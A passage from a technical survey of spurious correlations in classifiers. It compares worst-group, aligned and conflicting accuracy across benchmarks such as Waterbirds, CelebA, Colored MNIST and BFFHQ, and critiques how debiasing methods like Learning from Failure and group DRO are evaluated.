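CXRMultisite, a pneumonia dataset built from two hospitals' X-rays, is a more extreme case. About 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from the other, yet the measure is only 0.13 because pneumonia is rare in the data. If the classes were the same size, the same 90% split would give 0.53. To judge how strong a cue is, a reader should therefore also look at the attribute shares within each class.

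### Results by type of shift

*Change is Hard* compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, it tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best with three random seeds. The main results assume no attribute labels, either for training or for choosing a model, so algorithms that need groups, such as group DRO, treat each class as a group. The table shows WGA for ordinary training and two balancing methods on six of the datasets.

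| Dataset | Normalized mutual information | Normalized label entropy | ERM | Class resampling | DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.78 | 69.1% | 70.0% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | below 0.001 | 0.47 | 41.7% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.13 | 0.99 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.99 | 66.4% | 66.8% | 63.8% |
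| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.01 | 0.97 | 68.6% | 67.5% | 67.1% |

CheXpert has almost no spurious correlation to remove, because its attribute, which combines race and gender, carries almost no information about the label. Class resampling still raised WGA by 32.6 points. On the three datasets with nearly equal classes, resampling changed little. The large DFR gain on Waterbirds fits the earlier finding that class balancing also balances the groups in that dataset's validation set.

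The researchers then trained the backbone and the head separately, each on either ordinary or balanced data, and averaged the change in worst-group accuracy over the datasets assigned to each shift.

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Backbone (representation) | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
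| Head (classifier) | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

They conclude that ordinary training learns good enough features under spurious correlation and class imbalance, so training a new head suffices, but not under the other two shifts. This is consistent with the evidence on last-layer retraining. A rare attribute value that needs its own features would plausibly require a better backbone.

The average gain of 8.1 points is weaker evidence that the models stopped using a spurious cue. Without attribute labels, "balanced" presumably means balanced by class, and balancing classes does not weaken the correlation. Three of the four datasets that the paper marks for spurious correlation also have class imbalance. MetaShift, where cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, is the only one marked for spurious correlation alone. On MetaShift, the three methods that retrain the head changed WGA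 by −0.7, +1.0 and +3.0 points. Much of the average gain may therefore come from correcting for class imbalance.

The 1.1-point gain under attribute imbalance is also small compared with the variation between runs. Living17, a dataset of 17 kinds of living things, has exactly equal classes, so class resampling should make almost no difference. Yet class resampling scored 31.4% and ordinary training scored 27.7%, a difference of 3.7 points.

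Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group performance. Such pretraining does not change the balance of the groups, so better core features are a likely reason for the gain, although it could also change how much a network uses the attribute.

### Why precision can fall as worst-group accuracy rises

All examples in a group share a label, so the group's accuracy is a recall, such as the share of blond men whom the model labels blond. Precision for the blond class is the share of people the model labels blond who are blond. Across the models in *Change is Hard*, higher WGA was correlated with a higher group mean but with lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision of any class.

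A small example shows how this can happen. Among 1,000 people, 100 are blond. For simplicity, each class is one group.

| | Blond people labelled blond | Blond people missed | Others labelled blond | Others labelled correctly | WGA | Precision for "blond" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High threshold | 60 | 40 | 10 | 890 | 60% | 86% |
| Low threshold | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 50% |

With a lower threshold, the model finds 30 more blond people but mislabels 80 people who aren't blond. Its accuracy on non-blond people is still 90% because there are so many of them, but half of the people it labels blond are not. The paper warns that a model with high worst-group accuracy could therefore be unsafe for medical diagnosis, where false alarms can do harm.

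The paper calls this trade-off fundamental, which seems too strong. Both figures can improve if the model learns a better core feature, or if it relies less on the spurious feature and the test backgrounds are balanced. In the worked model with $c = 2$ and $t = 0$, removing a reliance of $b = 1$ raises WGA from 84.1% to 97.7%. With the class proportions of the Waterbirds test set, precision for "waterbird" rises from 77% to 92%. If WGA rises on Waterbirds while precision falls, that therefore suggests the threshold moved. The test is less clear on CelebA because gender still predicts hair color in the test set, so a model that stops using gender may lose some precision.

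### Limits of the decomposition

The attribute term disappears when the core feature determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds, and hair color does in CelebA. Once the bird is known to be a duck, the background adds no information about the label, so the ideal classifier ignores it even on unbalanced data. The formula therefore doesn't explain why ordinarily trained networks use the background.

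Puli and colleagues reproduced the problem with a linear model, 1,000 training examples and 300 inputs. One input always agreed with the label. Another, the spurious cue, agreed with it in 90% of the examples and was ten times as large. The rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Puli and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training's tendency to maximize the margin. They prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the input that always agrees with the label if the cue is large enough, few training examples conflict with it, and there are enough noise inputs.

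*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks on clustered data and finds that the preference for the cue can persist even when training controls the margin, so margins may not fully explain it. The network learns features of the larger clusters faster, and the spread of examples within each cluster keeps those features influential after training.

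Both results show why mutual information doesn't fully measure how dangerous a cue is. In the experiment with 300 inputs, mutual information would be the same whether the cue was ten times as large as the core feature or a tenth as large, but the cue's size affects how readily the model uses it. *Change is Hard* acknowledges that its measure leaves out how easily a model can infer the attribute from the input, and expects most attributes in its datasets to be easy to infer. Lim and colleagues measured both how well features in real images predict the label and how available they are to the network, and found that the shortcut features were less predictive than the core features but more available.

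The core term is also less stable than the framework assumes. For an unmistakable waterbird, it equals one divided by the share of waterbirds. This gives 4.3 in the Waterbirds training set and would give 2 if the classes were equal in size. Comparing the odds of two labels, as in the previous section, avoids the problem because $P(x_{\text{core}})$ cancels.

When there are several attributes, the framework assumes they are independent and multiplies together one term for each. In CelebA, being male multiplies the probability of "blond" by 0.136. If lipstick matched gender perfectly, it would add no information, but its term would multiply the probability by another 0.136. The estimated probability of "blond" for a man whose hair is not visible would then drop from 2.0% to 0.3%. The benchmark uses only one attribute per dataset. In earlier work cited in the benchmark paper, reducing reliance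 on one spurious attribute increased reliance on another. A WGA computed for only the first attribute could miss that increase.

Real datasets also combine these shifts, and researchers disagree about which ones each dataset contains, so an average over "spurious correlation datasets" depends on whose classification is used. *Change is Hard* lists three shifts for Waterbirds, spurious correlation and class imbalance for CelebA, and only attribute imbalance for MultiNLI, which other papers use to test spurious correlation. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes CelebA as a dataset for studying attribute imbalance, even though its attribute entropy is 0.98. In *Mind the GAP*, Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adopt the *Change is Hard* classification but say that their benchmarks combine spurious correlation with shifts in both attributes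 and classes.

### Experiments that control the mix

Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, varied class imbalance in medical images from several hospitals, with the hospital as the spurious attribute. They kept the attribute's frequency fixed at 90% in the minority class and 10% in the majority class. The minority class always had 100 images, and the majority class had up to 30 times as many. Group-mean accuracy was lowest when the classes were equal in size, rose with moderate imbalance and fell again at 30 to 1.

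They suggest that extra majority images help the network learn better features and rely less on the hospital, until the imbalance disrupts training. However, the total number of images also grew, from 200 to 3,100, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of class proportions from that of the amount of data. They inferred the change in reliance from the accuracies and from how clearly the groups separated in the network's features.

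Hackstein and Bender also show how a shortage of minority examples can create a spurious cue by chance. Suppose an irrelevant yes-or-no feature is present in half of all images. The probability that it takes the same value in all $n$ minority examples is $2^{1-n}$, or 1 in 512 for ten examples. Among 1,000 such features, about two would do so. More majority examples can show that these features are irrelevant, because about half of those examples will share the minority examples' value. Class imbalance and spurious correlation are separate terms in the formula, but class imbalance can lead to spurious correlation in a small dataset.

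Pan and colleagues independently varied the class proportions and the strength of the correlation within each class, testing 343 combinations on each of four datasets. Many unbalanced mixes had a group-mean accuracy close to that of the balanced mix, and some had a higher one. In a resampling test on a Waterbirds variant, oversampling towards equal groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, while oversampling towards an unequal mix chosen by their theory gave 54.1%.

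Classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can still differ in how much they rely on the background. In the idealized model, training with 64% of each class on its usual background gives a mean group accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 92.1% for balanced data. But the classifier still gives the background a tenth of the weight it gives the bird, and its worst-group accuracy is 89.7%.

Comparing many models can reveal more about the type of shift than a single score. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which one subpopulation made up 90% of the training data. In some datasets the subpopulation was correlated with the label, and in others the minority was only rare. When they plotted accuracy on the minority against accuracy on the majority, the curve bent more if there was a spurious correlation, and in controlled experiments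 it bent further as the correlation got stronger. Under a spurious correlation, there were also ranges where models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority, as one would expect if they did better by using the cue.

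## Experiments with a planted bias: aligned and conflicting accuracy

Researchers can also build a spurious correlation into the training data. They then know what the cue is and how often it agrees with the label. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) call an example bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the cue would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if the rule would misclassify it.

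### Three datasets

Colored MNIST is built from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Nam and colleagues drew ten colors at random and paired each with one digit. An aligned digit has its paired color, with a little random variation, and a conflicting digit has one of the other nine. Corrupted CIFAR-10 is built the same way from small photographs, with ten kinds of objects paired with ten kinds of image damage, such as frost, blur and pixelation.

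BFFHQ (Biased FFHQ) contains unaltered photographs of faces. The label is age, either young (10 to 29) or old (40 to 59), and the spurious attribute is gender. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, selected the photographs from a larger collection so that almost all the women were young and almost all the men were old. The table gives the training counts.

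| Dataset | Conflicting share | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 54,751 | 249 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 52,551 | 2,449 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 44,832 | 228 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42,820 | 2,242 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 19,104 | 96 |

Every image in Colored MNIST has both a digit and a color, so either can serve as the label. Nam and colleagues trained networks on both tasks with 99% of the examples aligned, and tested them on images where digit and color were unrelated. The color classifier scored 99.97% and the digit classifier scored 50.3%. When digit and color were also unrelated in training, the color classifier scored about the same, but the digit classifier scored 96.4%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the correlation lowered accuracy by 57 points when the label was the object, but by only about one point when the label was the type of corruption.

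Mutual information between two properties is the same whichever one is the label, so it cannot explain this asymmetry. Nam and colleagues conclude that a correlation does harm only when the attribute is easier to learn than the label.

### What pooling hides

Aligned accuracy and conflicting accuracy are each a weighted mean of the accuracies of several groups. In BFFHQ, the conflicting images show young men and old women. In Colored MNIST, ten digits and ten colors make 100 groups, of which 90 are conflicting. WGA is therefore at most the lower of the two accuracies, and it can be far lower.

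For example, Nam and colleagues built BAR, a set of photographs of six actions. The training images show each action in its usual place, and the test images show it elsewhere. Their method classified 63.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training. But its accuracy was 79.4% on climbing and only 33.7% on throwing, where ordinary training had reached 28.6%.

A pooled score can also look good when a model misclassifies most images of one class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared nine training methods, including ordinary training, in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*. On a version of Waterbirds in which 0.5% of the training images were conflicting, the best method was Softcon, which emphasizes examples that a biased model appears to get wrong. It scored 78.0% on the full test set and 77.7% on the conflicting part, while ordinary training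 scored 64.2% and 37.2%.

In the usual Waterbirds test set, 77.8% of the images show landbirds. If the test set in this comparison has a similar mix, a network that labelled every bird a landbird would score about 78% on both aligned and conflicting accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Softcon may not have done this, but the pooled figures do not rule it out.

### Different meanings of "unbiased accuracy"

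Many of these papers combine the two accuracies into one figure and call it unbiased accuracy. Nam and colleagues build their unbiased test sets with the same number of examples for each pair of label and attribute value. A tenth of the examples are therefore aligned when there are ten digits and ten colors, and half are aligned when there are two labels and two attribute values, as in CelebA.

The Colored MNIST test set in the 2022 comparison has 1,037 aligned and 8,963 conflicting digits, close to this one-in-ten share. But Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, give the aligned and conflicting accuracies equal weight on Colored MNIST. For a model with 99% aligned and 60% conflicting accuracy, the two conventions give

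$$0.1037 \times 99 + 0.8963 \times 60 = 64.0\%, \qquad 0.5 \times 99 + 0.5 \times 60 = 79.5\%$$

For BFFHQ, papers often report conflicting accuracy alone. Lee and colleagues explained in 2021 that half of a balanced test set would be aligned, and that a biased classifier may still get that half right, which inflates the score. The effect was large in the 2022 comparison, where ordinary training on BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting images gave 73.5% accuracy on a balanced test set but 48.8% on its conflicting half.

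The label on a published accuracy figure does not always show which convention the figure follows. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives the classifier a ready-made code for the attribute during training, so that the network is less likely to learn the attribute itself, and blanks out the code at test time. The paper reports 73.6% on an "unbiased" BFFHQ test set, compared with 53.3% for ordinary training.

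If half of those test images were aligned and ordinary training got nearly all of the aligned ones right, its conflicting accuracy would have to be about 7%. The figures are therefore probably conflicting accuracies. A reader who took the name literally could compare the new method's 73.6% with the 73.5% that ordinary training reached on a balanced set and conclude that the method achieved nothing.

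### Learning from Failure

The method that Nam and colleagues introduced along with their terms, Learning from Failure, trains two networks at once and needs no attribute labels. One network is meant to become as biased as possible. Its loss for an example is

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct class and $q$ is a constant, set to 0.7. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's effect on the network's weights by $p^q$. An example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual effect and one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. If color is easier to learn than shape, it becomes a color reader.

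The other network, which is the final classifier, uses the ordinary loss with a weight on each example:

$$W = \frac{L_{\text{biased}}}{L_{\text{biased}} + L_{\text{final}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{biased}}$ and $L_{\text{final}}$ are the two networks' ordinary losses on that example. If the final network's loss is 0.5, a conflicting digit on which the biased network's loss is 4 gets a weight of 0.89, while an aligned digit on which the biased network's loss is 0.01 gets a weight of 0.02. The method depends on the first network being strongly biased. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with the usual loss, accuracy on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting examples was 49.9%, no better than ordinary training.

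With the full method, accuracy on the unbiased test set rose from 50.3% to 74.0%. A network trained on data with no link between digit and color reached 96.4%, so the method recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the bias. Conflicting accuracy rose from 44.8% to 74.2%. The tables leave out aligned accuracy, but a tenth of the test set is aligned, so it must have been about 72%. Ordinary training classified nearly every aligned digit correctly, so aligned accuracy fell by about 28 points while both published figures rose.

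Li and colleagues showed this loss by reporting both aligned and conflicting accuracy. They could not reproduce the original results with the official code, so the table shows the figures from their own runs. In this version of Colored MNIST, the background is colored. The last column combines their two accuracies, weighted for a test set in which one digit in ten is aligned.

| Conflicting share in training | Method | Aligned | Conflicting | Equal weights | One in ten aligned |
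|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | Ordinary training | 100.0% | 2.0% | 51.0% | 11.8% |
| 0.5% | Learning from Failure | 43.0% | 61.4% | 52.2% | 59.5% |
| 1% | Ordinary training | 100.0% | 5.4% | 52.8% | 14.9% |
| 1% | Learning from Failure | 52.2% | 67.9% | 60.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | Ordinary training | 100.0% | 21.8% | 60.9% | 29.7% |
| 2% | Learning from Failure | 71.9% | 80.3% | 76.1% | 79.4% |
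| 5% | Ordinary training | 99.9% | 55.1% | 77.5% | 59.6% |
| 5% | Learning from Failure | 69.7% | 81.7% | 75.7% | 80.5% |

With 5% conflicting examples, Learning from Failure is almost 21 points better than ordinary training on one kind of "unbiased" test set and about 2 points worse on the other. Both columns use the same models and the same predictions.

### Using the attribute in reverse

Learning from Failure had higher accuracy on conflicting images than on aligned ones in every row of the table and in all four settings where the digits themselves were colored. The eight gaps range from 3 points, which is within the variation between runs, to 18 points, with standard deviations below 2. A network that ignored color would recognize a digit equally well in any color, apart from chance variation. These networks did worse when a digit had its usual color, so they still used color, but as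 evidence against the digit it was paired with.

The weights can produce this reversal. Color carries no information about the digit when all 100 digit-color combinations have the same total weight in training, so that aligned digits have a tenth of the weight. If 1% of examples are conflicting, this requires each conflicting digit to count 891 times as much as an aligned one. At higher ratios, a red background counts as evidence against the digit that usually appears on red.

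The formula for $W$ does little to prevent overshooting. If the final network starts to fail on an aligned digit, $L_{\text{final}}$ rises and the digit's weight falls. For a biased loss of 0.01, the weight drops from 0.09 to 0.005 as the final loss rises from 0.1 to 2. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* classifies the method as "be different" supervision, which pushes the final model away from an intentionally biased one, but a model that always predicts against the color is also different from the biased one.

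Conflicting accuracy rewards this behavior. In the hand-worked score model with $t = 0$, it equals $\Phi(c - b)$ and keeps rising as the reliance $b$ falls below zero, whereas WGA is highest at $b = 0$. The gain is largest with two classes. On BFFHQ, a classifier that called every man young and every woman old would get all the conflicting images right without learning anything about age. On Colored MNIST, a network that used color only to rule out the paired digit, and then guessed, would get 11% of the conflicting digits right. Reversed use could therefore raise conflicting accuracy most on BFFHQ, which is also the dataset that papers often score on conflicting images alone.

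Comparing aligned and conflicting accuracy is informative only if the two groups of examples are otherwise alike. Colored MNIST nearly meets this condition, since a digit's shape stays visible in any color. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, some kinds of damage hide more of the object than others, so a class's aligned images can be harder or easier than its conflicting ones. The results of Nam and colleagues on this dataset imply that Learning from Failure, with 1% conflicting training images, had about 58% aligned accuracy and 39.6% conflicting accuracy. The gap suggests that the network still associated each kind of damage with the class it usually accompanied in training, though less than under ordinary training, where the accuracies were about 99% and 14.2%.

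In the 2022 comparison, Learning from Failure probably reversed the bias on Waterbirds. With 2% conflicting training images, it raised conflicting accuracy from 47.5% to 75.7%, but the balanced score fell from 68.9% to 66.1%. Because half of the test images are aligned, these scores imply that aligned accuracy fell from about 90% to 56%. A paper that reported only conflicting accuracy would show a gain of 28 points and omit both declines.

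### Dropping one cue for another

Li and colleagues also planted two cues at once. In their Multi-Color MNIST, the left and right halves of the background had separate colors. The left color agreed with the digit in 99% of the training images and the right color in 95%.

| Left color | Right color | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aligned | Aligned | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
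| Aligned | Conflicting | 97.1% | 4.7% | 95.6% |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 27.5% | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% | 16.0% |

The network relied mainly on the left color after ordinary training and almost entirely on the right color after Learning from Failure. Someone who knew only about the left color would average over the right and find that Learning from Failure gave 52.2% accuracy on aligned digits and 51.9% on conflicting ones, compared with 16.4% on conflicting digits after ordinary training. Reliance on the left color would seem to be gone and the worst accuracy would have tripled, but the network recognized hardly any digits when neither color helped.

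Li and colleagues explain that the biased network finds only the more salient cue, so the weights never push the final network away from the other cue. Their method repeatedly searches for the way to split each class into two sets that makes the current classifier's confidence differ most between them, then gives more weight to the set where the classifier does worse. This reduced the dependence on the left color without creating the same degree of dependence on the right color, but its accuracy was still only 16.0% when both colors conflicted.

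### Choosing models by both accuracies

Lee and colleagues proposed three changes to such evaluations in 2022. They select settings and stopping times by the Align-Conflict score, the harmonic mean of the aligned accuracy $A$ and the conflicting accuracy $C$ on validation data:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{2AC}{A + C}$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of two unequal numbers. Accuracies of 99% and 60% give 74.7%, and 100% and 2% give 3.9%. Swapping $A$ and $C$ doesn't change the result, so reversed use lowers the score as much as ordinary use does. The score still pools classes, and someone must mark each validation example as aligned or conflicting to compute it.

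The criterion for selecting models makes a large difference. On Waterbirds with 0.5% conflicting images, Lee and colleagues found that conflicting accuracy, averaged over all nine methods, was 33.3% when they selected models by average validation accuracy and 52.1% when they used the new score. But that validation set has only six conflicting images, so the choice of model depends on a very small sample.

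The new selection rule may also limit reversal. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting digits, the scores of Learning from Failure imply an aligned accuracy of about 87%, which is higher than its conflicting accuracy of 74.9%. However, a reversal likely occurred on Waterbirds under the same rule.

Their second proposal is to also test weaker correlations, where 20% of the training examples are conflicting. On the balanced or near-uniform test sets of Colored MNIST, BFFHQ and Waterbirds, ordinary training then beat all three methods that need neither attribute labels nor advance knowledge of the kind of bias. On BFFHQ, it scored 95.5%, compared with 83.6% for Learning from Failure. Ordinary training still had gaps between aligned and conflicting accuracy of 7.3, 5.1 and 19.5 points on the three datasets, so there was a bias to correct. The corrections probably hurt learning of the core feature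 more than they helped by weakening the cue.

The third proposal is to use the same datasets and networks in every comparison. The choice of network may greatly affect the results for ReBias, which trains a model to differ from one that uses only small patches of an image. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting digits, ReBias scored 70.5% in the 2021 paper, which used a patch-based network for it. In the 2022 comparison, which used the same simple network for every method, ReBias scored 21.6% and ordinary training scored 34.6%.

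### What planting buys and what it costs

Planting a bias lets researchers vary one property of the correlation while keeping others fixed. In 2021, Lee and colleagues varied the number of different conflicting digits separately from how often the network saw them. Accuracy on Colored MNIST was 67.2% when conflicting digits made up half of each training batch but were drawn from a dataset in which only 1% of digits conflicted. It was 78.0% when they made up just 1% of each batch but were drawn from a dataset in which 5% did. The network did better in the second case even though color was a far more reliable cue, presumably because it saw more varied shapes among the digits it could not classify by color. A higher score can therefore come from learning the core feature better, even in a planted-bias experiment.

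The experiments of Hackstein and Bender (2025) and Pan and colleagues (2026), described earlier, brought some of this control to more natural images.

A drawback of planted cues is that they are simpler than most natural ones. A network can detect a background color from almost any pixel, which suits methods that assume the cue is easier to learn than the label. A hospital's imaging style or the scenery behind a bird consists of many weaker signs, some of which may be harder to learn than the core feature. In the 2022 comparison with 0.5% conflicting examples, Learning from Failure raised the overall score on Colored MNIST from 34.6% to 62.0%. On BFFHQ, where the cue is a person's gender in an unaltered photograph, the score went from 73.5% to 73.1%, and on Waterbirds it fell from 64.2% to 59.8%.

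## Comparing the score with direct tests of the model

Group accuracies compare different images, such as waterbirds on land with other waterbirds on water. Researchers can also test a trained model directly by editing its input or examining its features. These tests address three separate questions:

- Does the prediction change when only the spurious attribute changes?
- Can a classifier read the attribute from the features that the backbone produces?
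- Would a new head, trained on biased data, use the attribute again?

Only the first question is about reliance, and the answers can differ for the same model. Suppose a backbone reduces each photograph to two numbers, $z_1 = 2y + \varepsilon$ for the bird and $z_2 = a$ for the background, in the notation of the worked model. A head that uses only $z_1$ does not rely on the background and has a WGA of $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$. But $z_2$ still reveals the background perfectly. If someone fits a new head to equal-sized classes with 95% of the birds on their usual background, the best head computes the log-odds

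$$4z_1 + 2.94\,z_2$$

Dividing by 4 gives $2y + 0.74a + \varepsilon$, so the reliance is 0.74 and the WGA is 89.7%. The backbone is the same in both cases.

The head therefore has access to any attribute that a classifier can predict from the features, but it may not use it. If the features carry no information about the attribute within a class, however, the groups in that class must have the same distribution of scores. The attribute could still change individual predictions in ways that cancel out, as in the earlier example where a water background raised half the birds' scores and lowered the rest.

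### Features with less information about the attribute

In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) found that WGA was higher where features carried less information about the attribute. Their method needs no attribute labels for training. It first trains an ERM model and guesses the attribute from that model's output, since a model that relies on the background tends to classify any bird on water as a waterbird. These guesses were correct for the background in 94.7% of Waterbirds images and for gender in 84.0% of CelebA images.

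A second network then learns by comparing images. For a waterbird that the first model classified correctly, training pulls its features towards those of waterbirds misclassified as landbirds, most of which are on land. Training also pushes its features away from those of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, most of which are on water. The second network's WGA was 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ERM.

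Zhang and colleagues also estimated the features' mutual information with the label and with the attribute. The table compares the full method with three simpler ways of choosing which images to contrast. The mutual information estimates are in tenths.

| Images compared | Waterbirds WGA | Label information | Attribute information | CelebA WGA | Label information | Attribute information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
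| Chosen by class only | 62.3% | 3.59 | 4.84 | 61.5% | 2.29 | 3.22 |
| Pushed away from any other class | 82.2% | 3.59 | 1.60 | 79.2% | 2.34 | 2.38 |
| Pushed away from any image with the same ERM prediction | 86.1% | 3.50 | 0.16 | 75.0% | 2.08 | 2.13 |
| Full method | 88.5% | 3.56 | 0.02 | 88.8% | 2.44 | 1.45 |

The Waterbirds columns are good evidence that WGA rises as attribute information falls. Attribute information fell almost to zero and WGA rose by 26 points, while label information hardly changed, so a stronger core feature seems unlikely to explain the gain. The CelebA results are less clear because the third variant had less attribute information than the second but also a lower WGA, perhaps because its features carried less information about hair color. Its WGA also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

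The same problem affects their experiment with colored digits. As they made color a more reliable cue, ERM's WGA fell and its features carried more information about color. But the features also carried less information about the digit, so either change could have lowered WGA.

They support the link with a bound. Let the alignment loss be the average distance between the features of images with the same label but different attributes. For any label, with probability $1 - \delta$,

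$$L_{\text{worst}} - L_{\text{average}} \le B C_1 L_{\text{align}} + C_2 \max_g \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

Here $L_{\text{worst}}$ and $L_{\text{average}}$ are the worst-group and average losses within the class, $B$ limits the size of the head's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change, $C_2$ is the largest possible loss, $k$ is the number of groups in the class, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. For the 56 waterbirds on land, with $\delta = 0.05$, the last term alone is 73% of the largest possible loss, so the bound gives little information about that group.

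The bound also holds in only one direction. Similar features within a class limit the gap between its groups, but the gap can also be small when the features differ, because the head can give no weight to a difference that the backbone still encodes. The contrastive training acts on the features directly, so its results do not show whether other methods reach a high WGA in the same way.

### A new head on an old backbone

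In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether group DRO and similar methods learn better core features than ERM. They trained networks with each method on six image and text datasets, then used DFR to replace each network's head. On Waterbirds, this raised ERM's WGA from 68.8% to 91.1% and lowered group DRO's from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across the datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points after the heads were replaced.

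They conclude that group DRO gains mostly by weighting the features better in its last layer. The best group DRO models did not improve with a new last layer, which suggests that the one they had was already close to optimal. Better weighting would explain much of the 12.7-point lead on Waterbirds that remained after Wei and colleagues scaled ERM.

A Waterbirds score can be high even if the backbone was never trained on the dataset. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a head to the Waterbirds validation set, and got a WGA of 88.2%. Fine-tuning the backbone on Waterbirds before fitting the head raised this to 92.9%. With a larger network pretrained on more images, WGA was 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

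They also trained heads to predict the spurious attribute itself. On features from a Waterbirds network trained without data augmentation, such a head predicted the background with 91.4% accuracy on its worst group. Replacing the bird head can raise WGA by more than twenty points, but it would not change this figure because the backbone stays the same. The new head may well rely less on the background, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for texture, though the features still contain the background information whether or not it does.

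### Fresh heads trained on biased data

In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) compared the WGA of corrected models with the behavior of new linear classifiers on the same backbones. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA with six methods, froze each backbone, and fitted three kinds of classifier to its features. One was trained to predict hair color using the ordinary, biased training set, another to predict hair color using group-balanced validation images, and the third, a probe, to predict gender.

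They also tested a penalty that makes the average features of men and women more alike within each hair color:

$$L = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\lVert \mu_{c,\text{men}} - \mu_{c,\text{women}}\rVert^2}{d}$$

Here $\mu_{c,\text{men}}$ is the mean feature vector of men in class $c$, $C$ is the number of classes and $d$ is the number of features. The penalty requires gender labels during training. Each cell in the table gives the result without the penalty, then the result with it. The first three numeric columns show WGA, and the last shows the probe's ordinary accuracy. DebiAN is the method that Li and colleagues tested on digits with two background colors.

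| Method | Original head | New head, biased data | New head, balanced data | Gender probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 43.9 / 54.6% | 40.0 / 44.6% | 83.3 / 81.3% | 93.2 / 80.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 58.7 / 61.7% | 44.8 / 60.0% | 80.2 / 82.6% | 90.6 / 61.4% |
| JTT | 81.1 / 82.2% | 36.5 / 42.2% | 81.3 / 79.6% | 93.4 / 86.6% |
| DFR | 80.6 / 81.9% | 42.2 / 44.4% | 80.2 / 79.8% | 91.9 / 67.5% |
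| DebiAN | 64.4 / 65.4% | 45.4 / 52.6% | 80.0 / 79.6% | 92.8 / 65.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.3 / 88.0% | 40.7 / 64.1% | 81.3 / 84.4% | 92.5 / 72.2% |

Without the penalty, the original heads scored between 43.9% and 86.3%, but every new head trained on biased data scored between 36% and 46%. Group DRO's score fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, almost the same as ERM's 40.0%. The gender probes all scored above 90%. On these backbones, a high WGA did not mean that gender was hard to read or that a new head would resist the bias.

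The penalty changed group DRO's own WGA by only 1.7 points, but it raised the WGA of the new biased head by 23.4 points and lowered the probe's accuracy by 20.3. Two models with nearly the same WGA can therefore have quite different features. The probe and the new head can also give different results. With DFR, the penalty lowered the probe's accuracy by 24 points but raised the new head's WGA by only 2.

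Women make up 61.4% of the CelebA test set, so a probe that always predicted "woman" would score 61.4%. The probe's score of 72.2% for Group DRO with the penalty is only about 11 points higher. A more flexible probe might recover more, because distributions with equal averages can still differ in other ways.

Deng and colleagues state that neither the probe nor the new head shows that group DRO's original head used gender. A head trained to protect the worst group can give gender little weight while a head trained later gives it a lot, as in the example with two features.

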